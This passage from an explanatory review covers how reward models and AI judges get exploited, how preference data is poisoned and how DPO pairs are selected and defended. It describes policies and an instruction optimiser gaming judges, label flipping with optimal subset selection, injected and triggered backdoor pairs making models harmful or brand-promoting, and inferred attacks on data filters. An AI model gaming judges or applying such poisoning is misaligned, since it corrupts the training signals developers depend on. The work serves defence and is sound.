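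Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points as a share of all outputs and stayed there at the next check. The 33 runs with planted patterns gave 462 combinations of run and pattern, and 14 of these, spread over 12 runs, met that definition. In all 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in two.

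A control run shows that a judge's flaws may go unexploited if the policy rarely produces the responses that trigger them. One judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the policy learned to exploit this judge in all three runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. Without planting, the policy produced only 5 responses of any listed kind in 76,800 samples and did not learn to exploit any of them. But when the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer outside a box, exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Models presumably leave out the box without any planting.

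High overall accuracy did not protect the judge in that control run from exploitation either. It was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model its developers had built it from (97.9% against 93.3%), but training exploited the original model in only one of three comparable runs.

All 14 events occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives a larger reward to a success that is rare within its group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response receives an advantage of

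$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.87 at q = 0.2, typical of the hard problems, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, typical of the easy ones. A shortcut therefore gets the strongest reinforcement on problems the model rarely solves honestly. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain part of the contrast.

In the 24 core runs, the false-positive rate alone separated exploited patterns from the rest nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.974. Exposure was clearly better at predicting which pattern would come first. It also predicted this in six further runs with only two planted patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In three of these, the other pattern later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often. This evidence all comes from one small policy and a list of known patterns, so the ranking by exposure is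 better supported than any particular threshold.

An optimiser that can study a judge's verdicts can learn what the judge rewards instead of finding it by chance. Wahi ran a system in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another that reviewed contracts, while an AI judge checked the reviewer's reasoning against a human's. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain standard terms and rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no better at finding faulty clauses. Most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases and the pass rates come from single runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

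### Does patching each shortcut work?

The simplest defence is to control for length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. This reduces the gain from padding, but it raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because that model's text was short.

Developers can also add training pairs in which the shortcut loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their five features and reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This is a useful gain, but the models still contradicted the human majority on about a third of these pairs, even though the training targeted these features.

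Wu and colleagues tried a less specific fix, penalising a reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. For ordinary chat, this reduced the drop in accuracy under the reWordBench changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The benefit extended to changes unlike paraphrasing, so this training can protect against some shortcuts that nobody listed. But accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the category. For safety questions, the new model's accuracy dropped less under the changes but was still lower than the standard model's (73.1% against 75.3%). When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of cases.

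Causal training is meant to make the score depend on what makes a response good rather than on features that happen to accompany quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from a response. The reconstruction should be easy when the response addresses the question, and padding and flattery should help little. They used the reconstruction error to adjust how strongly each preference pair affected the reward model's training.

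For a model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of the gain disappeared when the model chose the best of eight responses. In that test, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the raw win rate stayed at 40.99%. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, from 89.73% to 88.24%, because a refusal can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues also warn that the method may reward answers that are relevant but false.

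They compared it with an earlier causal method, RRM, which adds artificial pairs, including ties in which neither response should win. Their adapted version of RRM raised accuracy on reasoning from 82.88% to 91.40% but lowered it on safety from 89.73% to 80.95%. *Selective Tie Learning* picks only the ties that should do most to reduce reliance on a shortcut.

Adversarial training is meant to find a reward model's failures before a policy exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that get a high score from the target reward model and a very low score from a second one. This method can miss responses that both models overrate.

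In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's own scores to search for its failures. At each word, a language model trained on the preferences proposes likely continuations, and the search picks the one with the lowest reward, producing good responses that score badly. A model trained on reversed preferences supplies bad responses that score well. Retraining on these failures improved robustness by 35–45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Although the search did not need a list of known shortcuts, the robustness test covered only padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. It therefore does not measure how many other failures remain.

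Wahi revised an AI judge's instructions four times to address leniency and known types of bug, but no revision raised exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. That is only three more programs out of 54, and a model had produced most of the reference scores, so the improvement could easily be chance.

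Lyu and colleagues tested patching by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and training still exploited the same pattern as in the original runs. In the other two they blocked the pattern that training had exploited first, but another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. The rule reduces one pattern's exposure to zero but does not fix the judge's other flaws. An exposure audit can help a developer decide which known pattern to block first, but it cannot rank patterns that nobody has measured. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find some outside their 14 families.

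## Can the rules for choosing training pairs be exploited?

Developers who train with DPO often make their preference pairs automatically. The model in training writes several responses to each prompt, commonly five, and a reward model scores them. The developer labels the highest-scoring response "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". Nobody has to read the responses, so the selection rule determines what the model learns from.

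### Errors at both ends of the ranking

The winner's curse applies twice here, because the chosen response tends to be overrated and the rejected one underrated. In the earlier example, where quality and error are independent and equally variable, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five responses differ on average by 3.29 points in score but only 1.64 in true quality.

This doesn't make the labels worse. In the same example, the reward model puts 25% of random pairs in the wrong order, but only about 8% of pairs made from the best and worst of five samples, and almost none when there are 200 samples. If errors were independent noise, drawing more samples would make the labels more accurate.

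Shortcuts cause more trouble, because the reward model gives the same bonus to every response that has the feature. Suppose half of the responses contain a list, lists make a response no better, and the rest of the score is normally distributed. Suppose also that the bonus is just large enough for the response with a list to win 65.5% of random pairs in which only one response has a list, the same share as in the dataset described earlier. If the developer keeps only the best and worst of five responses, the one with a list wins about 79% of such pairs. With 200 responses, it wins about 96%. A model that could see only whether a response has a list would then learn a reward gap of about 3.2, five times the 0.64 it would learn from random pairs. The selection rule strengthens the bias this much even though nobody has tampered with the data or the reward model.

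### What happens with 200 samples per prompt

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested whether more samples help in practice. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of the best and worst samples, and found no steady improvement on AlpacaEval 2 as the number of samples grew. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

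To find better pairs, they then calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of 200 scores for each prompt and picked out seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than best-against-worst pairs from five samples and 5 points more than best-against-worst pairs from all 200. AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so chance could move a win rate by a point or two, which makes the 3-point gain less certain than the 5-point one.

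A further run with 400 samples per prompt shows where the gain comes from. The table gives length-controlled win rates for the same model.

| Chosen response | Rejected: lowest | Rejected: μ − 2σ | Rejected: μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4% | 50.7% | 46.8% |

Replacing only the rejected response raised the win rate by 7 points, while replacing only the chosen one lowered it slightly, so overrated winners were not the main problem in this experiment. Using a rejected response with an average score worked nearly as well as using one at μ − 2σ, so avoiding the lowest-scoring response seems to matter more than the exact score of the one used instead.

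Training on best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They argue that these extreme pairs are outliers that soon leave the model with little to learn. DPO trains on the pairs without the reward model's scores, so their argument also assumes that the model can easily tell apart responses with very different scores. That is plausible if the lowest-scoring of 200 responses is often broken. The win rates alone aren't enough to tell whether overfitting or scoring errors at the bottom of the ranking explain the result.

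Their final recipe takes the rejected response from five random samples and the chosen one from the whole pool. With this recipe, win rates rose as the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last increase. The recipe still relies on the reward model's highest scores, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs a strong reward model.

### Should the reward gap be large or small?

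A margin filter keeps or discards a pair according to the gap in reward between its two responses. Published filters differ in which gaps they keep, partly because they measure different gaps.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, favour pairs with a large gap in score. They generated four images per prompt, scored them with an external reward model and trained an image generator on different selections of the six possible pairs. Training on the pair with the largest gap was fastest and gave the best result, the smallest gap gave the worst, and using all six pairs fell in between. If four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, the first is clearly the best, but the order of the other three may be noise. Small gaps also did badly when Xiao and colleagues trained language models, where pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ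 gave a win rate of only 34.6%.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, favour small gaps, but they measured the gap with the implicit reward, which DPO derives from the probabilities of the model being trained. They sampled eight responses per prompt, chose one of the 28 possible pairs by this gap, and only then labelled it with a separate gold reward model. Smallest-gap pairs worked better than random pairs, and largest-gap pairs worked worse. The implicit reward agreed with the gold label on 55% of the smallest-gap pairs and 63% of the largest-gap pairs, so labels for the smallest-gap pairs gave the model more new information.

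These two findings are compatible, because a small gap in the external score means that the label is unreliable, while a small gap in the implicit reward means that the model in training hasn't yet learned which response is better. Both findings would support choosing pairs with a large gap in the external score and a small gap in the implicit reward.

The harder case is data that already has labels. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, calculate the gap as the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, using a separate model that has already been through preference training. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. Their argument is that the strength of a DPO update is proportional to

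$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\text{gap}}}$$

which is 0.5 at a gap of zero and about 0.05 at a gap of 3. In their DPO experiments on four datasets, the selected pairs beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate, and beat the full dataset on three of the four. The gain over random selection is consistent but small.

By contrast, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that only pairs with medium influence gave steady improvement. A pair's influence is how far a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. The researchers sorted 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by estimated influence and trained on each group. The low-influence group made models worse at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, while the high-influence group helped at first and then led to overfitting.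 Estimating influence takes a lot of compute, so their practical filter keeps pairs in the middle range of two measures that need less, one of which is the implicit reward gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the 64% of pairs that passed the filter gave a win rate of 84.0% over the starting model, compared with 77.6% for all the data, 74.8% for a random 64% and 82.7% for a filter based on an external reward model.

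The filter chose different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that helps one model may harm another. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar for ordinary fine-tuning examples. They selected better data with feedback from the original target model than with feedback from a copy already trained on 5% of the examples.

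| Study | Source of the gap | When the label arrives | Best pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | External reward model | With the scores | Largest gap |
| Xiao and colleagues | External reward model | With the scores | Large gap, avoiding the lowest response |
| Yang and colleagues | Model in training | After selection | Smallest gap |
| Qi and colleagues | Separate aligned model | Before selection | Lowest gap, including negative values |
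| Zhang and colleagues | Model in training, after a first pass over the data | Before selection | Middle range |

The last two rows conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with a low implicit gap also tend to have low influence, and Qi and colleagues keep those pairs first. The difference in selectors may explain some of this. A label is more likely to be wrong if a model that has already trained on the pair still ranks it the opposite way from its label than if the pair is difficult for a separate model. The two filters also keep very different shares of the data. Until somebody runs both on the same data with the same selector, a developer can't treat either rule as generally correct.

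### Does active selection beat random selection?

Active selection means labelling the pairs that look informative. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested three ways of doing this on human comparisons of summaries. Each method repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the most promising one to the training set, up to 4,096 in total. The first method picked the comparison that the reward model was least sure about. The other two used an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are combined. One picked the comparison on which the members disagreed most, and the other picked the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None did significantly better than random selection.

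The ensemble methods rely on disagreement between members as a sign of error, but the two were only weakly correlated, at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. The simpler method had a different flaw. A reward model's predictions are often uncertain for pairs on which people also disagree, and the labels for those pairs depend partly on chance.

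*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar result with newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on freshly sampled responses. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave little or no gain in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

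Active selection did help in one setting. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness against a weak reward model, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points, while active selection lowered it by 0.4. The results under random selection varied widely because some runs collapsed and others didn't. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger starting models.

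These results don't rule out every form of active selection. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picks the pairs with the largest implicit gaps, which Yang and colleagues had already found to be worse than random. The smallest-gap rule remains more promising, but the 2026 experiments didn't include it.

### Manipulating a choice made from logged data

Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, show how somebody can steer a selection without touching the data. They studied developers who choose between image generators using a log of images made in advance. A bandit algorithm, which spends a limited number of trials on the most promising candidates, decides which generator's next image to score. The standard version always picks the generator with the highest value of

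$$\text{average score so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number that this generator has had. The second term gives neglected candidates another chance.

The attacker can read the log and make small changes to the reward model's weights before the algorithm runs. Because the log and the rule are fixed, the attacker can work out every comparison in advance. Each comparison becomes an inequality, such as "at trial 40, the second generator must beat the first". The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies all the inequalities.

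Dictating the whole sequence for K generators and T trials requires satisfying (T − K)(K − 1) inequalities, which is 194 for three generators and 100 trials. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward model and data that vary in every direction, a solution almost surely exists once the model has more weights than there are inequalities. Under stronger assumptions, the size of the change also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of weights, so larger reward models are easier to manipulate discreetly.

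In a test with five image generators and two public reward models, the attack succeeded 90–100% of the time on about 80% of prompts. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect, so ordinary noise would not cause the same failure. Shuffling the first half of the log before running the algorithm greatly weakened the attack, because the attacker had solved the inequalities for a different order. This defence requires keeping the new order secret from the attacker.

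The experiment concerns choosing a model, not training pairs, but a preference-data filter also has a fixed dataset, a known cut-off and a scorer that is often public. Shuffling the pairs would not protect a filter that scores each one separately, because their order doesn't affect which ones pass.

### What could an attacker who knows the filter do?

The attacks below follow from how the filters work. They are inferred threats, not experimental results.

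Under best-against-worst selection, an attacker who can add just one response that the reward model badly overrates can make it the chosen response, however good the others are. Developers can prevent this by sampling every response from their own model, but the model can still find such responses if they repeat the process over several rounds of training.

A filter that keeps pairs with a large gap between their external reward model scores would admit a pair in which one response is full of shortcuts and the other is plain. The more the shortcuts raise the first response's score, the more easily the pair passes.

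The filter that Qi and colleagues propose has a more direct weakness, because it ranks pairs by the signed gap rather than its absolute size. Suppose the selector correctly prefers one response by 3 points. With the right label, the gap is +3 and the filter probably discards the pair as too easy. If an attacker flips the label, the gap becomes −3 and the filter is more likely to select the pair. DPO also updates strongly on it, with a weight of about 0.95 if the model in training agrees with the selector. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable, but their rule does not remove them.

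Such a filter would also concentrate the bad data. If an attacker supplies 1% of the pairs in a dataset, and all of them are among the 10% that the filter keeps, they make up 10% of the training set. Random selection would leave their share at about 1%.

Ranking by the absolute gap would exclude these confident contradictions, but it would also exclude correctly labelled pairs that the selector gets confidently wrong, which are some of the most useful in the dataset. A middle-range filter is harder to target because the attacker has to keep the gap within limits that depend on the model and the rest of the data. An attacker with a similar model could estimate those limits, and the overlap that Zhang and colleagues found within model families suggests that a model from the same family would help.

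## How can poisoned preference data steer a reward model?

A filter can only concentrate poisoned pairs that are already in the dataset. An attacker can create them by injecting new preference pairs, which requires supplying both the responses and the labels, or by flipping the labels on existing pairs.

What an attacker can change depends on their position. A paid annotator sees two finished responses and controls only the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most realistic threat. A user who rates a chatbot's answers also chooses the prompt, but the model writes the responses. A company that supplies a dataset, or runs the platform on which other developers train, could both inject preference pairs and flip labels. Even more people can influence public datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences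 dataset (SHP), which several of the experiments below use, takes its labels from Reddit upvotes and downvotes.

### How many votes does it take?

If 100 people compare the same two responses and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B, a Bradley-Terry model trained on their votes scores A 0.41 higher than B. An attacker who flips 11 of A's votes changes the count to 49 against 51, and the model then scores B slightly higher. An attacker who can only inject votes needs 21 of them, because a flip moves a vote from A to B, while an injected vote only adds one to B.

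The more honest votes there are, the more votes an attacker must flip or add. If 6,000 votes prefer A to B and 4,000 prefer B to A, the attacker needs to flip 1,001 votes or add 2,001 to make B win. But if nobody has compared A with B, one vote is enough. The amount of data an attacker must poison therefore depends less on the size of the whole dataset than on how much of it bears on the preference the attacker wants to change. This largely explains why published attacks poison anywhere from well under 1% to 25% of the data.

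### Teaching a preference that the clean data never mention

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the easy case, where the two responses in each poisoned pair are identical except for format. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed those that contained the format under test. They then added a few poisoned pairs in which only the response labelled as preferred had the format. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose each version about half the time.

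| Injected pairs | Chose the bold version | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest dose was at most about 100 pairs. With only 200 test pairs, chance can move these figures by several points, so the first step for bold text means little. But chance can't plausibly explain a 20-point jump for lists.

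The researchers then trained language models against the biased reward models. These reward models had seen at least 1.4% biased pairs, so the result for doses under 1% applies only to the reward model. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, made the language model use more bold text and lists than before. This happened even when the reward model had received no injected pairs, so deleting every example of a format did not fully prevent the bias. Online training, which samples new responses as the model changes, increased the bias further. One round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as an offline run on 60,000, and further rounds added more.

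A similar bias can arise without an attacker, when a feature happens to be more common in better responses. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the preference dataset consisted of a model's own responses, and those with a particular keyword tended to be better. The resulting reward model scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of new pairs, and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO was higher for that response in 74.4%.

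Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed earlier, in *Best-of-Venom*, that an attacker can plant content as well as formatting. In their scenario, the attacker wants a model to mention a company, product or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to SHP's 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a 44,000-pair subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (4.6%). Most of the poisoned pairs ranked a reply with the desired mention above one that the original labellers had rejected. Others taught the reward model to prefer the desired sentiment to its opposite.

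The share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred a planted reply to the one the original labellers had chosen rose from 22.2% to 87.8% on HH-RLHF and from 64.7% to 89.8% on SHP. The starting figure for SHP was high, presumably because a language model had written the planted replies and Reddit users had written the originals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the poisoning.

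The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote 32 responses per prompt, the reward model chose the best, and the researchers trained the language model on the chosen responses. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of prompts. By this standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment succeeded. In ten of the twelve positive cases, the final language model made the desired mention on at least 95% of prompts, including irrelevant ones. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and five of those cases never exceeded 3%.

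However, the researchers also planted replies in the examples used for the language model's initial fine-tuning, where they made up 5.1% of the SHP data and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF data. This matters because a reward model can reinforce a mention only if the language model produces it. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in the desired way in more than 5.3% of its samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore expect an attacker who can reach only the reward model's data to succeed mainly with very common names. The models were also small by today's standards, and the 2024 percentages do not show how much data an attack on a current model would need.

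A trigger is a fixed string that an attacker adds to certain prompts so that the model misbehaves only when the string is present. Clean data never contain the trigger, so no clean label contradicts the poisoned ones. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness. In the poisoned pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and flipped the label. After five rounds of training with 4% of the pairs poisoned at random, GPT-4 rated the responses to triggered prompts 3.43 out of 5 for harmfulness. When the researchers instead poisoned the pairs that a cleanly trained model ranked most confidently, poisoning only 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, gave a rating of 3.42.

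Without a trigger, the honest labels counteracted the flipped ones. The same selection method then had to flip 25% of the labels to do as much damage as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information. An attacker would have to corrupt a very large share of the data to do that much damage. The best pairs to flip also differed between models. The pairs chosen for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those chosen for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker would need access to the target model or a closely related one.

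### Why choosing labels to flip is a subset-selection problem

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain mathematically how an attacker could choose which preference labels to flip. They study DPO with a log-linear policy, which gives each response a list of fixed features ψ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$. Training changes only the weights θ.

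For one preference pair, let v be the features of the response labelled as preferred minus those of the other. The DPO loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\ln \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta(\theta\cdot v - b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where b is a constant that depends on the starting model. σ(z) is the probability that the model gives to the label. Differentiating the loss with respect to θ gives the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the pair's pull on the weights:

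$$\text{original label: } -\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v \qquad\quad \text{flipped label: } +\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$$

Subtracting the original gradient from the flipped one gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v = \beta v$$

The σ terms cancel, so the change does not depend on θ. If the model already gives the original label a probability of 0.9, the pair pulls with a strength of 0.1 in one direction before the flip and 0.9 in the other direction after it. At a probability of 0.5, both strengths are 0.5. The two strengths always add up to 1, whatever the policy has learned.

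An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. Training settles where all the pulls, including a regularisation penalty for moving far from the starting weights, add up to zero. Let g be the sum of the pulls from the clean data and the penalty at the weights that the attacker wants. The attacker then needs a set of flips whose changes cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flipped}} \beta v_i = -g$$

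The 60–40 vote is the simplest example. Suppose β = 1, there is no penalty, and there is one feature, with v = 1 for the 60 pairs that prefer A and v = −1 for the 40 that prefer B. At the weight where A and B tie, the pulls from the clean data add up to −10. Flipping one of A's votes adds 1 to this sum, so ten flips produce a tie and the eleventh reverses the preference.

With one feature, it doesn't matter which of A's votes the attacker flips. With hundreds of features, each pair shifts the model in a different direction, and the attacker has to find a subset whose effects add up to the right total. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Yang and colleagues give two approximate methods and prove conditions under which the methods find the right flips. The attacker can't reach some targets because no subset of the existing pairs gets close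 enough.

They also prove that if features have length at most 1, each flip changes the total by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/2β flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A smaller β reduces the effect of each flip, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found in experiments that models trained with a smaller β were easier to poison. The two findings are compatible because a smaller β also weakens the pull of the honest pairs and lets the model move further from where it started.

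The result is exact only for log-linear policies. Training a full language model also changes the features, so the effect of flipping a preference label usually depends on the current policy, and an attacker can only estimate it in advance.

### How large does a poisoned set need to be?

Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest number of label flips that would produce a given reward model. If the features are fixed and there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels lead to the same model, so an attacker can replace a large set of flips with a smaller one. In simulations, this reduced the number of flips needed once pairs outnumbered features by about five to one. More features make a model harder to attack this way.

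They then applied their method to an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. The method needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and 20–30% fewer on one of 160,800 pairs, where it flipped only 3.5–4% of labels. On the larger dataset, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker, and one model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. The theory assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label smoothly, whereas a real annotator has to choose one response or the other.

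*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the number of preference pairs an attacker must inject, for both RLHF and DPO. These bounds grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues cite this as showing that an attacker needs a large number of pairs, but an upper bound only shows how many are enough. The paper's lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of clean pairs, so when the dataset is large it falls below zero and sets no minimum.

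The gradient argument shows that a single flipped or injected pair can change the total gradient by at most 2β. If the clean pairs oppose the attacker's goal, each one adds to the gradient that the attacker has to cancel, so the number of poisoned pairs must grow with the dataset. Trying to make a model generally harmful when most pairs favour harmless responses is close to this case. If the clean pairs are irrelevant to the goal, the attacker has to overcome only the regularisation penalty, which does not grow with the dataset. Attacks that rely on a trigger, or on a format missing from the clean data, are close to this case.

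The studies also define success differently. Nika and colleagues require the whole policy to end up close to a chosen target, while the experiments measure only one behaviour, such as mentioning a brand. Nika and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the full training setup and can write a response with any features required, neither of which is true of an annotator. A large dataset therefore gives some protection against an attacker who wants to reverse what the model learns from it, but very little against one who wants to add a new behaviour.

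### Do filtering and robust training help?

Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their planted replies hard to detect automatically because the replies closely resemble the originals. They suggest drawing the reward model's data and the fine-tuning examples from different sources. In their test, a clean reward model seldom chose the planted replies until most of the language model's responses contained the target. Using separate sources is an easy precaution, but it fails if the same attacker can reach both.

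A developer who knows which feature to look for can delete every pair that contains it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold text and lists in ordinary, unpoisoned data. Deleting the pairs removed the bias, but it also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench fell in every category, for example from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. A better method was to train the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, with a penalty if the quality score tracked the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. Safety accuracy barely changed, at 82.9%, and the other categories changed by about a point or improved. But this method requires a way of counting the feature, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has noticed.

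Noise-aware losses don't need to know what the attacker wants. A common form assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong and corrects for it:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If annotators flip 11% of the labels at random in the 60–40 example, A's share falls to about 57.8% on average, and the correction formula restores it to 60%. But if an attacker flips 11 of A's votes, the share falls to 49%, and the formula lowers it further to 48.7%. The formula moves every share away from 50%, so it cannot recover a majority that an attacker has reversed. Taking the median of several labels for each pair limits the influence of any one annotator, but not that of the dataset's supplier.

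*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence on its analysis of the attack. Flipping a pair's label changes the gradient by βv, so the length of βv measures how much damage the flip could do. A flip reverses the direction of v but not its length, so a defender can calculate this score without knowing which labels are false. The paper's method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores before training. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

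For any attack with at most K flips among N pairs, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by no more than

$$\text{clean bias} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain, and the clean bias is the error that comes from discarding the others. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With no defence, the same K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The general limit that the researchers prove for the clean bias is already larger than that. Trimming therefore offers a better guarantee only if the discarded pairs would have taught the model much the same as the rest. The guarantee also requires a log-linear policy, weights that stay within a bounded region, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

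The researchers tested the method on 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, where lower is better. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the soft version to 0.064. This is the most favourable test possible for the defence, because it ranks pairs by the same score as the attacker and should remove nearly every flipped label.

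A targeted attack, which chooses which labels to flip in order to produce a particular policy, was much harder to stop. With a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118, or 9%. Across three datasets, trimming combined with this penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the harm from discarding or down-weighting good data could outweigh the benefit. A developer who expects an attacker to control 1% of the labels could therefore do better without this kind of defence.

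Trimming may also miss the easiest attacks. In each pair that Zhang and colleagues injected, the two responses differed only in formatting, so their features are probably very similar and the pair would have a low impact score. Each pair has only a small effect, but these effects can add up to a strong preference when no unpoisoned pairs counteract them.

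## How can votes, prompts and copied models move an arena ranking?

Anyone can vote on an arena, whereas an attacker who wants to poison a preference dataset has to find a way into it. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but users can still influence the ranking through their prompts and votes, and developers can influence it by choosing which models to enter.

### How an extra candidate can reverse the top two

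Suppose 100 voters compare models A and B, and 55 of them prefer B. A third model, C, then enters. The 55 rank the three models B, A, C, and the other 45 rank them A, C, B. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count gives a model one point for every model that a voter ranks below it:

| Model | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 90 | 145 |
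| B | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

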